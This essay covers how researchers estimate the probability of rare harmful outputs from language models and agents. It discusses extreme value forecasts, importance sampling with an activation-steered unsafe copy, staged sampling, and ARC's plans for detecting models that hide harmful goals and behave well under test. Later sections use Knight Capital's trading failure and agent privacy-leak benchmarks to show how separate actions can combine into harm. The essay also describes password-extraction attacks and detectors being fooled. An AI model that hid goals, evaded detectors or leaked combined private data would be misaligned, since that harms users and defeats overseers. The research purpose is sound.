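Schwarzer and Niekum tested the method on 85,601 real user prompts from WildChat that its moderation data mark as toxic. The behaviour they forecast was starting a reply with a word from a list of offensive words. They tested eleven open models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Each forecast used 44 prompts, and they repeated it 200 times. For every model, the typical forecast was too low at some deployment size. At the deployment size where the forecast was furthest below the true probability, the true probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. This error showed no clear trend with model size.

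The result is a useful warning, but 44 prompts is a very small evaluation set, and choosing each model's worst deployment size makes the errors look larger than a typical user would find. Schwarzer and Niekum also examined five other scores on WildChat data, using 5,000 prompts to forecast the highest score among 50,000. Four of the five forecasts were too high on average. One of these four was for nearly the same offensive-word behaviour in the smallest Qwen model. That forecast was too low with 1,000 prompts but too high with 5,000 or 25,000, so a developer can't assume the method errs in a particular direction.

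### Training a model to have a forecastable tail

Part of the forecast error depends on the shape of a model's tail, so Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs at random into a small evaluation set and a large deployment set. They forecast the highest deployment scores from the evaluation set and adjust the model to reduce the error. To avoid making the model more dangerous, they normally allow only adjustments that would lower the risk score of the input involved.

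Their main test is a game in which the system prompt contains a password and users try to extract it. About 0.3% of the prompts are optimised attacks, so an evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contains none and a deployment set of 891 usually contains at least one. On passwords held back from training, the method reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60, which means the typical error fell from a factor of 57 to a factor of 1.8. Training the model directly to keep the password secret, or correcting the forecasts afterwards without changing the model, reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6.

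In a second test, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and about 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps. The new method reduced the squared error by a factor of 14, no better than ordinary training for a higher score, which reduced it by a factor of 15. Adding a simple correction to the forecasts raised the factor to 52 for the new method and 26 for ordinary training.

The first attempt on the real WildChat prompts failed. The forecasts improved greatly, but the models no longer gave usable replies and produced mostly asterisks. A penalty for changing the model's ordinary behaviour had applied to the wrong part of its output. Schwarzer and Niekum don't count these runs as successes. A gentler version of the method kept the replies normal in 79 of 80 checks and reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2, so the error itself fell by less than a factor of 2.

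All of these models were trained on samples that included the rare kinds of input they would later face. In one experiment, the evaluation sets contained only the mildest kind of password attack, and the deployment sets contained only the other kinds. The untrained model's forecast was typically off by a factor of about 5,000, and training reduced this to a factor of about 5. But the training used the same split, so it included examples of the attacks missing from the evaluation sets. The method can prepare a model for a kind of input that a small test will probably miss, as long as the developer already has examples of it.

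### Whether a predictable tail is a safer one

A model that leaked its password in reply to every prompt would be perfectly predictable. Training only for predictability can push a model toward this behavior, because one way to correct a forecast that is too low is to make the model more likely to leak the password on ordinary prompts.

Schwarzer and Niekum tested this by removing the rule that allows only risk-reducing adjustments. The forecast's squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest leak probability on new passwords rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. With the rule in place and the same early version of the training, the leak probability fell to a few in a trillion, but the squared error rose to 6.4. The more accurate forecast therefore came with the more dangerous model. The final version of the training, which makes a new random split at every step, improved both the forecast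 and the model's safety.

Even then, the model trained to be more predictable was no safer than the one given ordinary safety training. Both kinds of training reduced the highest leak probability by about 40 orders of magnitude. The researchers later tested larger models to see whether training had only moved the leaks further into the reply. They sampled 8,064 longer replies from each model. The original model leaked the password in 388, and neither trained model leaked it in any.

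Forecasts are mainly useful for deciding what to do with a model. A developer with a reliable forecast of a 13% worst-query risk can delay the release, restrict who has access, or accept the risk knowingly. A low forecast from an unreliable method is more dangerous than a high one from a reliable method if the developer releases the model because of it. Forecasting also doesn't require testers to cause many severe failures, unlike sampling methods that deliberately induce them. But a forecast covers only the probability of one chosen behaviour, not the damage that behaviour would do.

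### When the Swiss franc broke free

Banks have used extreme value theory for decades to estimate market losses larger than any in their data. In *Pitfalls and Opportunities in the Use of Extreme Value Theory*, Diebold, Schuermann and Stroughair (1998) called the enthusiasm for it in finance "partly appropriate but also partly exaggerated". A currency shock in 2015 supports both parts of that view.

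The Swiss National Bank had capped the franc's value at 1.20 francs to the euro. On 15 January 2015 it removed the cap, and the franc rose by about 16% in a day. In *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models*, Danielsson (2015) calculated how likely such a move was under several standard models, given the previous 1,000 days of exchange rates. Extreme value theory gave about once a century. The next best model gave once in millions of years, and for two others the probability was too small to compute.

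The estimate of once a century is far better than the others, but it changed greatly with the data used. In the tables that accompany *What the Swiss FX shock says about risk models* (2015), it rises to once in 4,880 years with only the latest 500 days of data, and to once in 2,790 years with data ending in 2012. On the day of the shock, the method's 99% VaR for a €1,000 position was €13.90, and the actual loss was more than ten times that.

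The end of the cap corresponds to the missing input type. While the central bank held the rate, the daily changes were tiny and contained no information about what would happen when the cap ended. The models that relied most on recent volatility underestimated the risk before the shock and overestimated it afterwards. One of them had a VaR of about €2 on the day of the shock and €218 two trading days later. Danielsson points out that the jump had closed the gap between the capped price and the market's price, so there was no longer reason to expect a second jump of that kind.

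Information from outside the price data would have helped. In *SNB's Danthine*, a Risk.net report, the central bank's vice-chairman said it had been "absolutely certain" that the cap would end, and denied that the shock was unpredictable. A trader could have known that a different kind of day was coming without knowing when it would come or how far the franc would move. AI developers are often in the same position when they plan to give a model a new tool or offer it in another language.

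The theory suits language models better than financial markets in some ways. It assumes independent draws from a fixed distribution, but turbulent days in markets come in clusters. A developer can sample evaluation queries independently, although attackers in deployment will copy whatever works. An elicitation probability also can't exceed 1, so its average always exists, which is not guaranteed for financial losses.

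The larger advantage is that a developer can create the missing inputs. It can write 1,000 queries that use a planned new tool and measure their elicitation probabilities, whereas nobody in 2014 could sample a day on which the cap ended. The developer won't know how common these queries will be, but it can fit a separate line for them and forecast over a range of volumes. If the queries had the scores in the first table, the worst-query risk would be 0.046 for 10,000 uses of the tool and 0.26 for a million.

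## Estimating rare harmful outputs with a deliberately unsafe copy

Anthropic's forecasts start from an elicitation probability for each query in the evaluation set, but ordinary sampling estimates small probabilities poorly. With importance sampling, a tester instead draws the rare answers more often than the model would give them, then corrects the estimate for this oversampling.

### Sampling from the wrong model on purpose

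Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x to a query, and let h(x) be 1 if x is harmful and 0 if it isn't. The elicitation probability is the sum of p(x)h(x) over all possible answers. Now take a second model, which gives x with probability q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The right-hand side is an average over answers from the second model. A tester can therefore draw k answers from that model and calculate

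estimate = (1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

The weight of an answer x is the ratio p(x)/q(x). The estimate is correct on average as long as the second model can produce every harmful answer that the first can.

Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a query, and an unsafe copy of it gives the two harmful ones much more often:

| Answer | Original model, p | Unsafe copy, q | Weight, p/q |
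|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 |
| Harmful answer A | 0.09% | 30% | 0.003 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.01% | 20% | 0.0005 |

A hundred answers from the copy might include 50 refusals, 30 of A and 20 of B. The refusals add zero to the sum, so the estimate is (30 × 0.003 + 20 × 0.0005)/100 = 0.001, which is the true probability. The standard error is about 13% of that value. Sampling the original model directly would take about 57,000 answers to reach the same precision.

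A badly chosen copy can give a wrong estimate with no sign that it is wrong. Suppose the copy produces A only 0.1% of the time and B 49.9% of the time. A's weight is now 0.9. A sample of 100 answers has a 90% chance of containing no A, in which case the tester gets an estimate of about 0.0001. This is ten times too low, even though it is based on about 50 harmful answers with equal weights. If A appears once, the estimate is about nine times too high. The average over many repetitions would still be right, but a tester normally runs the test only once.

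### The same method for loan losses

Financial analysts use importance sampling to simulate large losses on loans. Suppose a bank has 1,000 loans, each with an independent 1% chance of default this year, and wants to know the probability of at least 30 defaults. The answer is about 1 in 5 million, so an ordinary simulation would almost never produce such a year. If the analyst raises every default rate to 3%, about half of the simulated years have 30 or more defaults. A year with exactly 30 gets a weight of

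(0.01/0.03)³⁰ × (0.99/0.97)⁹⁷⁰ ≈ 0.0000019.

With 10,000 simulated years, the standard error is about 2.5% of the true probability. An ordinary simulation would need about 8 billion years to match that.

This precision depends on the assumption that the loans default independently. Suppose instead that 4% of loans default in a recession, which happens one year in 100, and slightly under 1% default in other years, so the average is still 1%. The chance of 30 or more defaults is then almost 1 in 100. The simulation can't reveal this dependence between defaults, because it uses whatever joint distribution the analyst gives it.

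Language models are easier to work with in this respect because nobody has to assume a joint distribution for the words. The software computes p(x) for any answer, including how each word depends on the ones before it. The uncertain parts are h(x), which somebody has to judge, and the choice of queries.

### Steering a model toward harmful answers

The unsafe copy has to misbehave often, but in the same ways the original occasionally does. Angell and colleagues make one by activation steering. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. The team averages the activations at one layer over a set of harmful examples and over a set of harmless ones, then takes the difference. Adding a multiple of this difference to the activations while the model is writing makes harmful answers more likely, with no retraining.

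Strong steering produces more harmful answers, but the original may hardly ever give those answers, and then a few samples determine most of the estimate. Two adjustments keep the copy closer to the original. The first mixes the two models' probabilities at every step, so that the copy can produce anything the original can. The second steers only the beginning of the answer and lets the original write the rest. For the rest of the answer, p and q are equal, so those words cancel out of the ratio. The team chooses the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point by searching on a tenth of the queries, then uses the same settings for all of them.

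### One answer against 10,000

Before testing the method, Angell and colleagues measured how much harmful behavior a single answer per request can miss. They gave five small open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) 313 harmful requests from a public test set, without any tricks to get past the models' safeguards. They first generated one answer to each request by always choosing the most likely next word, then sampled 10,000 answers to each. They used another model to judge which answers were harmful.

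| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one try | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Which of two models appears safer can depend on how many answers are sampled per request. Below about 1,000 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B did, but above that number it gave them to more. A tester who compared the two using only a few answers per request would have picked the less safe model for a service that receives the same request thousands of times.

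Errors by the judge could inflate the last column. If the judge wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, a model that never gave a harmful answer would appear to have given one to 63% of the requests. But the low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests the judge wrongly flagged no more than about 1 in 50,000 of that model's answers. Such errors are therefore unlikely to explain most of the 74% for Llama-3.1-8B, unless its refusals are much harder to judge.

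With importance sampling, 1,000 answers from the unsafe copy generally gave about the same probabilities as 10,000 from the original. The team estimates that the method reduces the number of answers needed by a factor of 10 to 20 overall, far less than the factor of 570 in the invented example, where the copy was close to ideal. The team also tested sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (making up facts) on 20 leading questions each, and the method worked for both. The reduction was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two.

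These checks cover only probabilities of about 1 in 10,000 or higher, because the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 direct samples contained no harmful answer. Some published estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. Even 10,000 harmless samples could not confirm that estimate, because by the rule of three they would show only that the probability was below about 3 in 10,000. The estimate may be right, or it may be too low because the copy missed the most likely route to a harmful answer, as it did with answer A.

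The probability of a harmful answer also depends heavily on how a request is worded. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to get past the safeguards. For one request about spreading a prejudice, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer was about 1 in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst rewording. When the team sampled answers to the worst rewordings directly, harmful ones appeared about as often as estimated. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore of little use in predicting how the model will respond to a user who asks for the same thing in different words.

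The team then used the estimates for 30% of the rewordings to predict the highest probability among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. A random split puts some rewordings of almost every request in both groups, so the second group contained no new topics.

The method requires access to the model's internals, which a developer has but an outside tester usually lacks. The experiments covered only single answers from models that don't reason at length before answering. For a conversation of several turns, the weight is the product of the ratios for each turn, and the errors multiply. If the variation in each turn's ratio increased the number of samples needed by half, the tester would need about 3,300 times as many samples (1.5²⁰) over 20 independent turns. Steering only a few turns would reduce that number, but the tester would have to guess which turns lead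 to the harm.

### Multiplying the probabilities of worse and worse behaviour

A tester can also reach a rare event in stages, without an unsafe copy or access to the model's internals. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, present a method of this kind called RARETRAP. It requires a numerical measure of severity and a series of rising thresholds. If F₁, F₂ and F₃ are the events that a reply passes the first, second and third thresholds, then

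P(F₃) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ given F₁) × P(F₃ given F₂).

Suppose a tester measures severity by the length of a reply in tokens (words or parts of words) and wants to know how often a reply exceeds 20,000 tokens.

1. Send the model 1,000 random prompts. Suppose the longest 10% of the replies exceed 500 tokens.
2. Start from those 100 prompts and keep altering them slightly, rejecting any change that brings the reply below 500 tokens. The rule for making changes also preserves the prompts' original relative frequencies. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts whose replies pass 500 tokens. Suppose 10% of these replies exceed 2,000 tokens.
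3. Do the same again, starting from the prompts that passed 2,000 tokens. Suppose 10% of the new set exceed 20,000.

The estimate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000. The procedure takes 2,800 prompts, because the 100 best from one stage count toward the next. If the prompts within each stage were independent, the standard error would be about 16% of the true probability, compared with 60% for 2,800 prompts sampled directly. The real error is larger than 16% because altered prompts resemble the ones they came from. Estimating the probability of an event ten times rarer takes one more stage and 900 more prompts, while direct sampling would need ten times as many prompts as before.

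Eshra and colleagues applied the method to two failures that waste computing power: very long replies and replies that repeat themselves almost endlessly. They generated each prompt by turning 200 random numbers into 40 tokens, using the vocabulary of a small "surrogate" model. These are some of the results for very long replies, all with the same surrogate:

| Model | Estimated probability of at least 20,000 tokens |
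|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.4, very high reasoning effort | 1.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.39% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0.13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high reasoning effort | 0.034% |

In nearly all of GPT-5.4's longest replies, hidden reasoning used up the allowance and the model returned no visible text. Claude's figure may be low partly because its provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts.

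Eshra and colleagues warn that these probabilities are for comparing models under fixed conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in real use. One reason is that the estimates depend on the surrogate. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the estimate for very long replies was 54.5% when the model served as its own surrogate and 0.93% with the surrogate used in the table. Neither set of prompts resembles what people type, so even a perfect estimate would be of little use for predicting an operator's bill.

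The estimates agreed with direct sampling in the four settings where the team used both methods. All the published estimates are above 1 in 5,000, where direct sampling is still practical, so the method's accuracy for much rarer events is unknown.

Staging also requires milder versions of a failure that the earlier stages can select for, and some failures have none. A reply of 2,000 tokens may be a step toward one of 20,000. But if a model misbehaves only when it sees a secret phrase, a prompt containing most of the phrase may look as safe as any other, and the first stage would then keep prompts for reasons unrelated to the failure. Similarly, an agent might delete the only copy of a file without any warning in its earlier behaviour.

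### Estimating a catastrophe without triggering it

Importance sampling and staging both have to produce the bad output at some point. The Alignment Research Center, a research non-profit, wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe even when nobody can find an input that causes one. Testers can try only a tiny share of possible inputs, and users or attackers may later search harder. A model that hides a harmful goal may also behave well whenever it suspects a test.

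Such a model would presumably misjudge its situation sometimes. The chance of this might be far too small to observe, but the centre expects it to be much larger than the chance that a harmless model causes a catastrophe by accident, because catastrophic actions are complicated. If so, an estimate could be wrong by a large factor and still distinguish the two models.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* illustrates how one might estimate the probability of a failure without observing it. Suppose a program that detects catastrophes raises an alarm only when three conditions all hold, and each holds for one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of an alarm is 10⁻¹⁸. Observing an alarm would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but a few million are enough to estimate how often each condition holds.

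As with the bank's loans, the result depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If one cause produces all three, the true probability could be as high as 10⁻⁶, a trillion times the estimate. A hidden plan could be such a cause. The estimator therefore has to find the connections inside the model, which is much harder than multiplying three numbers.

The Alignment Research Center describes a simple case where its own early approach fails. One layer of a network computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input. The next layer computes the same function again and checks whether the two answers match, which they always do. A method that models one layer at a time doesn't keep track of how the first answer was computed, so it treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

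### From small language models to random networks

The first experiments found that searching for inputs worked better. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often random text from a known distribution would make tiny language models, with one, two or four layers, choose a particular next token. The true probabilities were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, and the researchers measured them by running about 4 billion inputs. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 inputs.

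Two of the methods used importance sampling to look for inputs that produced the token. Another method needed no such input. It split each set of final activations into two parts and paired every first part with every second part, which turned 65,000 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. This method assumed that the two parts were independent. Both kinds of method beat direct sampling, but importance sampling was more accurate.

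Wu and Hilton also give an example in which importance sampling must fail. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen string, so importance sampling has no such inputs to reweight. But treating the output as random gives a good estimate of the string's probability, 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

Later work casts some doubt on the advantage of importance sampling. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* finds that the importance sampling methods often return zero for the rarest tokens on the same test. Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true answers, which a developer wouldn't have. The newer study scores the estimates without that adjustment and adds a staged method that works on activations instead of prompts.

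When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, the staged method was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with the pairing method on the two-layer model. The pairing method did better when underestimates counted more, because most of its errors were overestimates.

The Alignment Research Center has since turned to simpler networks, where it aims to match or beat direct sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies untrained networks with random weights. The method uses the weights to calculate how the averages, variances and more complicated statistics of the activations change from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network.

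In one experiment, the method used as much computing power as about 5,700 direct samples. Direct sampling was less accurate than guessing zero for events rarer than about 1 in 5,700. The method's error stayed below 30% for events as rare as about 1 in 570,000. This is the clearest evidence so far that analysing a network can beat sampling it, but it doesn't yet apply to any model that people use. Wu and colleagues say their method has good guarantees only for random networks, and trained networks have structure that random ones lack. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center opened a public contest to improve on its algorithms, again for random networks.

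A good estimate would also be useful in training. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably low.

### Whether the detector can be trusted

All of these estimates depend on a detector for the bad outcome, the h(x) in the importance sampling formula. As with the rule of three, harm that the detector always misses adds nothing to the estimate. The bank in the loan example doesn't have this problem because it can count defaults.

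False alarms are especially disruptive in importance sampling. In the three-answer example, a refusal has a weight of about 2 and harmful answer A has a weight of 0.003. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among the 100 answers, the estimate rises by 0.02, which is 20 times the true probability.

The Alignment Research Center accepts that a model smarter than its detector could fool the detector, but argues that the detector needs only a small chance of catching each catastrophe. Suppose a model with a hidden harmful goal acts on that goal in one test input in a billion, and the detector recognises one in a million of those acts. The measured rate would be 10⁻¹⁵, which is a million times too low but would still expose the model if a harmless model set off the detector even less often.

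That condition on false alarms is extremely strict. The results for Olmo-3-7B can't rule out that the judge in that study has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 50,000, 20 billion times higher than 10⁻¹⁵. The Alignment Research Center itself says that frequent false alarms would defeat the plan. The plan would also fail if there were a catastrophic act that the detector had no chance of recognising and the model knew which act it was.

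The centre suggests using a weaker but trusted model as the detector and giving it advantages, such as more time, permission to question the stronger model, and experiments to check the answers. It also hopes to distinguish actions that are harmless from those the model designed to look harmless. It has not made better detectors a priority because it thinks the estimation problem is more likely to make the plan fail.

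The reply is weaker when a developer trains on the estimate instead of only measuring it. Training would reward the model for avoiding acts that the detector might catch, but would not discourage acts that the detector always misses.

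## Knight Capital's 45 minutes of errors: testing actions separately and together

Most of the estimates so far concern one chosen behaviour, usually in a single answer. But an agent takes many actions in a run, and actions that are harmless separately can cause a loss together. This happened with the software of Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. Knight lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes the failure. Knight accepted the order without admitting or denying its findings.

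### Three harmless changes

Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller orders and sent them to exchanges. Knight stopped using one of the router's features, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter added up the shares traded and stopped Power Peg once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter earlier in the program and didn't retest Power Peg.

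In 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Over several days in late July, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last one, and nobody checked the work.

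When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and so kept sending orders after it had filled the customer's request. From 212 customer orders, the router made about 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own in 74 others. The eventual loss averaged about $10 million a minute, or $2 million for each customer order.

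| Change | Likely result without the other two |
|---|---|
| Moving the counter | None, because nothing switched Power Peg on |
| Reusing the flag | None, because the update would have removed Power Peg from every server |
| Missing one server | One server would have lacked the new feature |

The losses these changes would have caused separately add up to roughly nothing, so the subadditivity of expected shortfall doesn't cover this case. Testing the new code on an updated server would also have found no fault, because the code worked.

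Knight's staff then made the problem worse by returning the seven good servers to the previous version of the code, which is normally a safe step. Incoming orders still carried the flag, so Power Peg started on those servers too.

### Limits on parts but not on the total

Knight had limits on individual orders and on some trading groups. The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control connected that limit to the router. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion, over 3,000 times the limit. A monitoring program displayed the growing positions, but it didn't show the limits or issue alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Before the market opened, another system had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

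The SEC found that Knight did not compare the orders leaving its router with those entering it, and had no limit on the whole firm's exposure that automatically blocked further orders. Either control would have worked whatever the cause of the fault. An operator can place similar controls on an agent, such as a spending limit that covers a whole run, without predicting which actions will combine badly.

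In its own reviews, Knight had mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that each one worked, but it hadn't considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk accidentally used test data in the live market, and it responded by fixing that particular system. When it announced a $12 million penalty, the SEC (2013) said that brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what would limit the harm. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) that the losses from the router's errors pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy.

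The SEC also lists steps that could have prevented the failure, including having a second person check the update and retesting Power Peg in 2005. *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (2013), on the engineering blog Kitchen Soap, objects to this kind of reasoning because a list of what people failed to do doesn't explain why they acted as they did. The objection also matters to testers, because the three changes stand out in hindsight. They were among all the changes Knight had made in nine years, and nobody had a reason beforehand to test those three together.

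### What two separate percentages leave open

Suppose an agent reads private data in 10% of its runs and sends a message outside the company in 10%. Either action may be part of its job, but a run that contains both could leak the data. For any two events A and B, the chance of both lies within these bounds:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)).

The upper bound holds because two events can't occur together more often than either one does. The lower bound is above zero only when the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, which forces some overlap. For this agent, the chance of both actions in one run is between 0% and 10%. If the actions are independent, it is 10% × 10%, or 1%.

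The table compares three agents that would get identical results on separate tests. In the second and third rows, each action costs $100 and the costs add up. In the last row, only the combination does harm, and it costs $10,000.

| | Never together | Independent | Always together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with both actions | 0% | 1% | 10% |
| Mean loss, if costs add up | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| 95% expected shortfall, if costs add up | $100 | $120 | $200 |
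| Mean loss, if only the combination costs | $0 | $100 | $1,000 |

When costs simply add up, separate tests are enough to find the mean, because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means however the events are related. Separate tests aren't enough to find the expected shortfall, which is twice as high in the last column as in the first. When the harm comes from the combination, they aren't enough to find even the mean.

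Independence is a poor assumption for agents, because the same task often calls for both actions. A request to email a client a summary of their account requires the agent to read private data and send a message. But a developer may have trained the agent never to send messages after reading private data, and two 10% figures are consistent with either case.

Running more separate tests doesn't narrow the range for the combination. After a million runs with private data but no email, and another million with email but no private data, a tester would know both percentages very precisely, but the combined rate could still be anywhere from 0% to 10%. Complete runs with both tools narrow the range quickly. In 300 of them, the tester should see about 30 combinations if the actions always occur together and about three if they are independent. If the tester sees none, the rule of three puts the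 rate below about 1%. A tester who already has logs of complete runs only needs to count the runs with both actions before summarising each action separately.

Separate tests are enough to show that a combination of actions is rare when one of the actions is itself rare. If the agent sends outside messages in only 0.1% of its runs, the combination can't occur in more than 0.1% of them. An operator can lower this limit by requiring approval for outside messages, without knowing how the two actions are related.

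Wrongly assuming that actions are independent can cause a larger error when more actions are involved. If three actions each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that all three occur is 0.1% if they are independent, but it can be as high as 10% if they are not.

### Order, repetition and covering every pair

If an agent has ten tools and makes five tool calls in a run, it can choose five different tools in 252 ways, or 30,240 if the order matters. If it can also use a tool more than once, there are 100,000 possible sequences, and 10²⁰ for a run of 20 calls. Both order and repetition affect safety. An agent can leak private data if it reads the data before sending a message, but not if it sends the message first. Knight's losses came from repetition, because its system correctly sent a few small orders for each customer and then sent thousands more by mistake.

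Software testers reduce the work by covering only small combinations of settings. A program with ten on/off settings has 1,024 possible configurations, but six tests are enough to try every pair of settings in all four of its states. Everything is off in the first test. Each setting is then on in a different three of the other five tests, which works because there are exactly ten ways to choose three tests out of five. Any two settings are both on in at least one test, and each is on in at least one test where the other is off. Covering every group of three settings in the same way takes no more than 13 tests.

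The case for this approach is that most software failures involve only one or two factors, and progressively fewer involve three or more. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this the interaction rule, but warns that testing every pair is not enough. Knight's failure is an example. Four tests can cover every pair of Knight's three changes: one with none of the changes and three with two changes each. All four would probably have passed, because the large loss needed all three changes.

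*Efficient Methods for Interoperability Testing Using Event Sequences* (Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues, 2012) applies the same idea to the order of events. Two tests, one running the events in any order and the other in reverse, cover both orders of every pair. Covering every order of every three events takes more tests, but for ten events it takes far fewer than the 3.6 million needed to try every possible order. In the basic method, each event happens exactly once, so the tests would not have included Power Peg's repeated stock orders.

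These savings are smaller for agents. A tester can choose which tools and files are available, but the agent chooses which to use and when. The same test can also give different results each time. If a combination causes harm on 1% of attempts, the tester must run each of the six tests about 300 times, or 1,800 runs in total, to have a good chance of seeing the harm.

Coverage figures for agents can also be misleading. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the share of available tools that the agent used at least once during testing. If an agent with ten tools used just one in each of ten runs, and a different one each time, its tool coverage would be 100% even though no run combined tools. *AgentAssay* measures coverage of the agent's paths separately.

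A tester can avoid listing combinations of actions by letting the agent finish and assigning one loss to the whole run, as a trader does at the end of the day. Each combination then counts as often as the agent produces it. But rare combinations seldom appear in the tests, and a single score doesn't show which step went wrong. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) therefore reports how much private data an agent discloses through each tool as well as overall.

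### Tests in which only the combination is harmful

*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built from combinations of harmless information. In its introductory example, a user asks an assistant to prepare an expense report. The bank statement contains a restaurant charge, and the calendar has a matching lunch. The contacts list identifies the other guest as a recruiter for a competitor, and the search history includes a query about non-compete agreements. The assistant concludes that the user may be looking for a new job and mentions this in the report, which goes to the user's manager.

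The test has 1,000 invented tasks, each with six tools, of which the agent needs two to five. Each tool it needs returns information for the task and one fragment of a secret. No single fragment reveals the secret. The agent first chooses its tools, then receives prerecorded results from them and writes an answer. It never needs to disclose the secret to do the task.

Six models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, completed 98.0% of the tasks on average and disclosed the secret in 88.6%. The best model disclosed it in 86.4%.

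| Tool results needed to infer the secret | Tasks completed | Secret disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.3% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 90.9% |
| 4 | 97.1% | 91.4% |
| 5 | 99.2% | 93.4% |

Most of the increase in leaks comes when the secret is split across three results instead of two. A secret in more pieces leaks more often because the task requires the agent to use every piece. A privacy test that examined each tool's results separately should find almost nothing wrong, because Qiao and colleagues removed tasks in which one result gave the secret away.

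Instructions to protect privacy helped only a little. For four models with reasoning turned off, the best instruction reduced disclosure from 89.4% to 86.7%. With reasoning turned on, the best instruction reduced it from 81.4% to 69.8%. Training Qwen3-32B on examples of safe answers reduced its disclosure rate on new tasks from 78.4% to 64.8%.

The 88.6% is roughly the chance that an agent leaks a secret when a task has already brought the fragments together. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not an estimate of how often agents leak secrets in real use. If one real task in 1,000 brought the fragments together, the overall rate would be about 0.09%. The harm would also depend on who read the answer, which the disclosure rate does not measure.

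Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Tests the Testers?*, looked for harmful sequences that existing agent safety tests miss. Their method has three steps:

1. Take an existing test and have a language model turn its cases into short rules, such as an instruction never to resolve an ambiguous recipient without asking. Keep a small set of rules that prevents all the failures in the test.
2. Have a model list possible sequences of tool calls, work out how each could go wrong, and write realistic requests that would lead to them.
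3. Give the agent the new requests, add the rules to its instructions one at a time, and count the cases that remain unsafe after the last rule.

In one new case, a user asks the agent to reply to an email about an invoice and to use the payment link from that email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from a different, possibly malicious email. Each tool call is valid, but the error is in how the agent connects them.

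With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the share of new cases that stayed unsafe ranged from 12.8% to 78.0% across 12 environments. In a later experiment with stronger models, GPT-5 did best, with rates between 6.6% and 13.4% in five environments. The model that judged safety is wrong about 8.5% of the time, so some of GPT-5's remaining failures may be errors by the judge.

Chen and colleagues conclude that existing tests leave more than 20% of unsafe patterns uncovered, which goes further than their data. They measured the share of their own generated cases that remained unsafe, and nobody knows how those cases relate to all the unsafe patterns an agent could produce, a set they describe as unbounded. The results do show that passing one of these tests, or following rules derived from it, is weak evidence that new sequences of the same tools will be safe.

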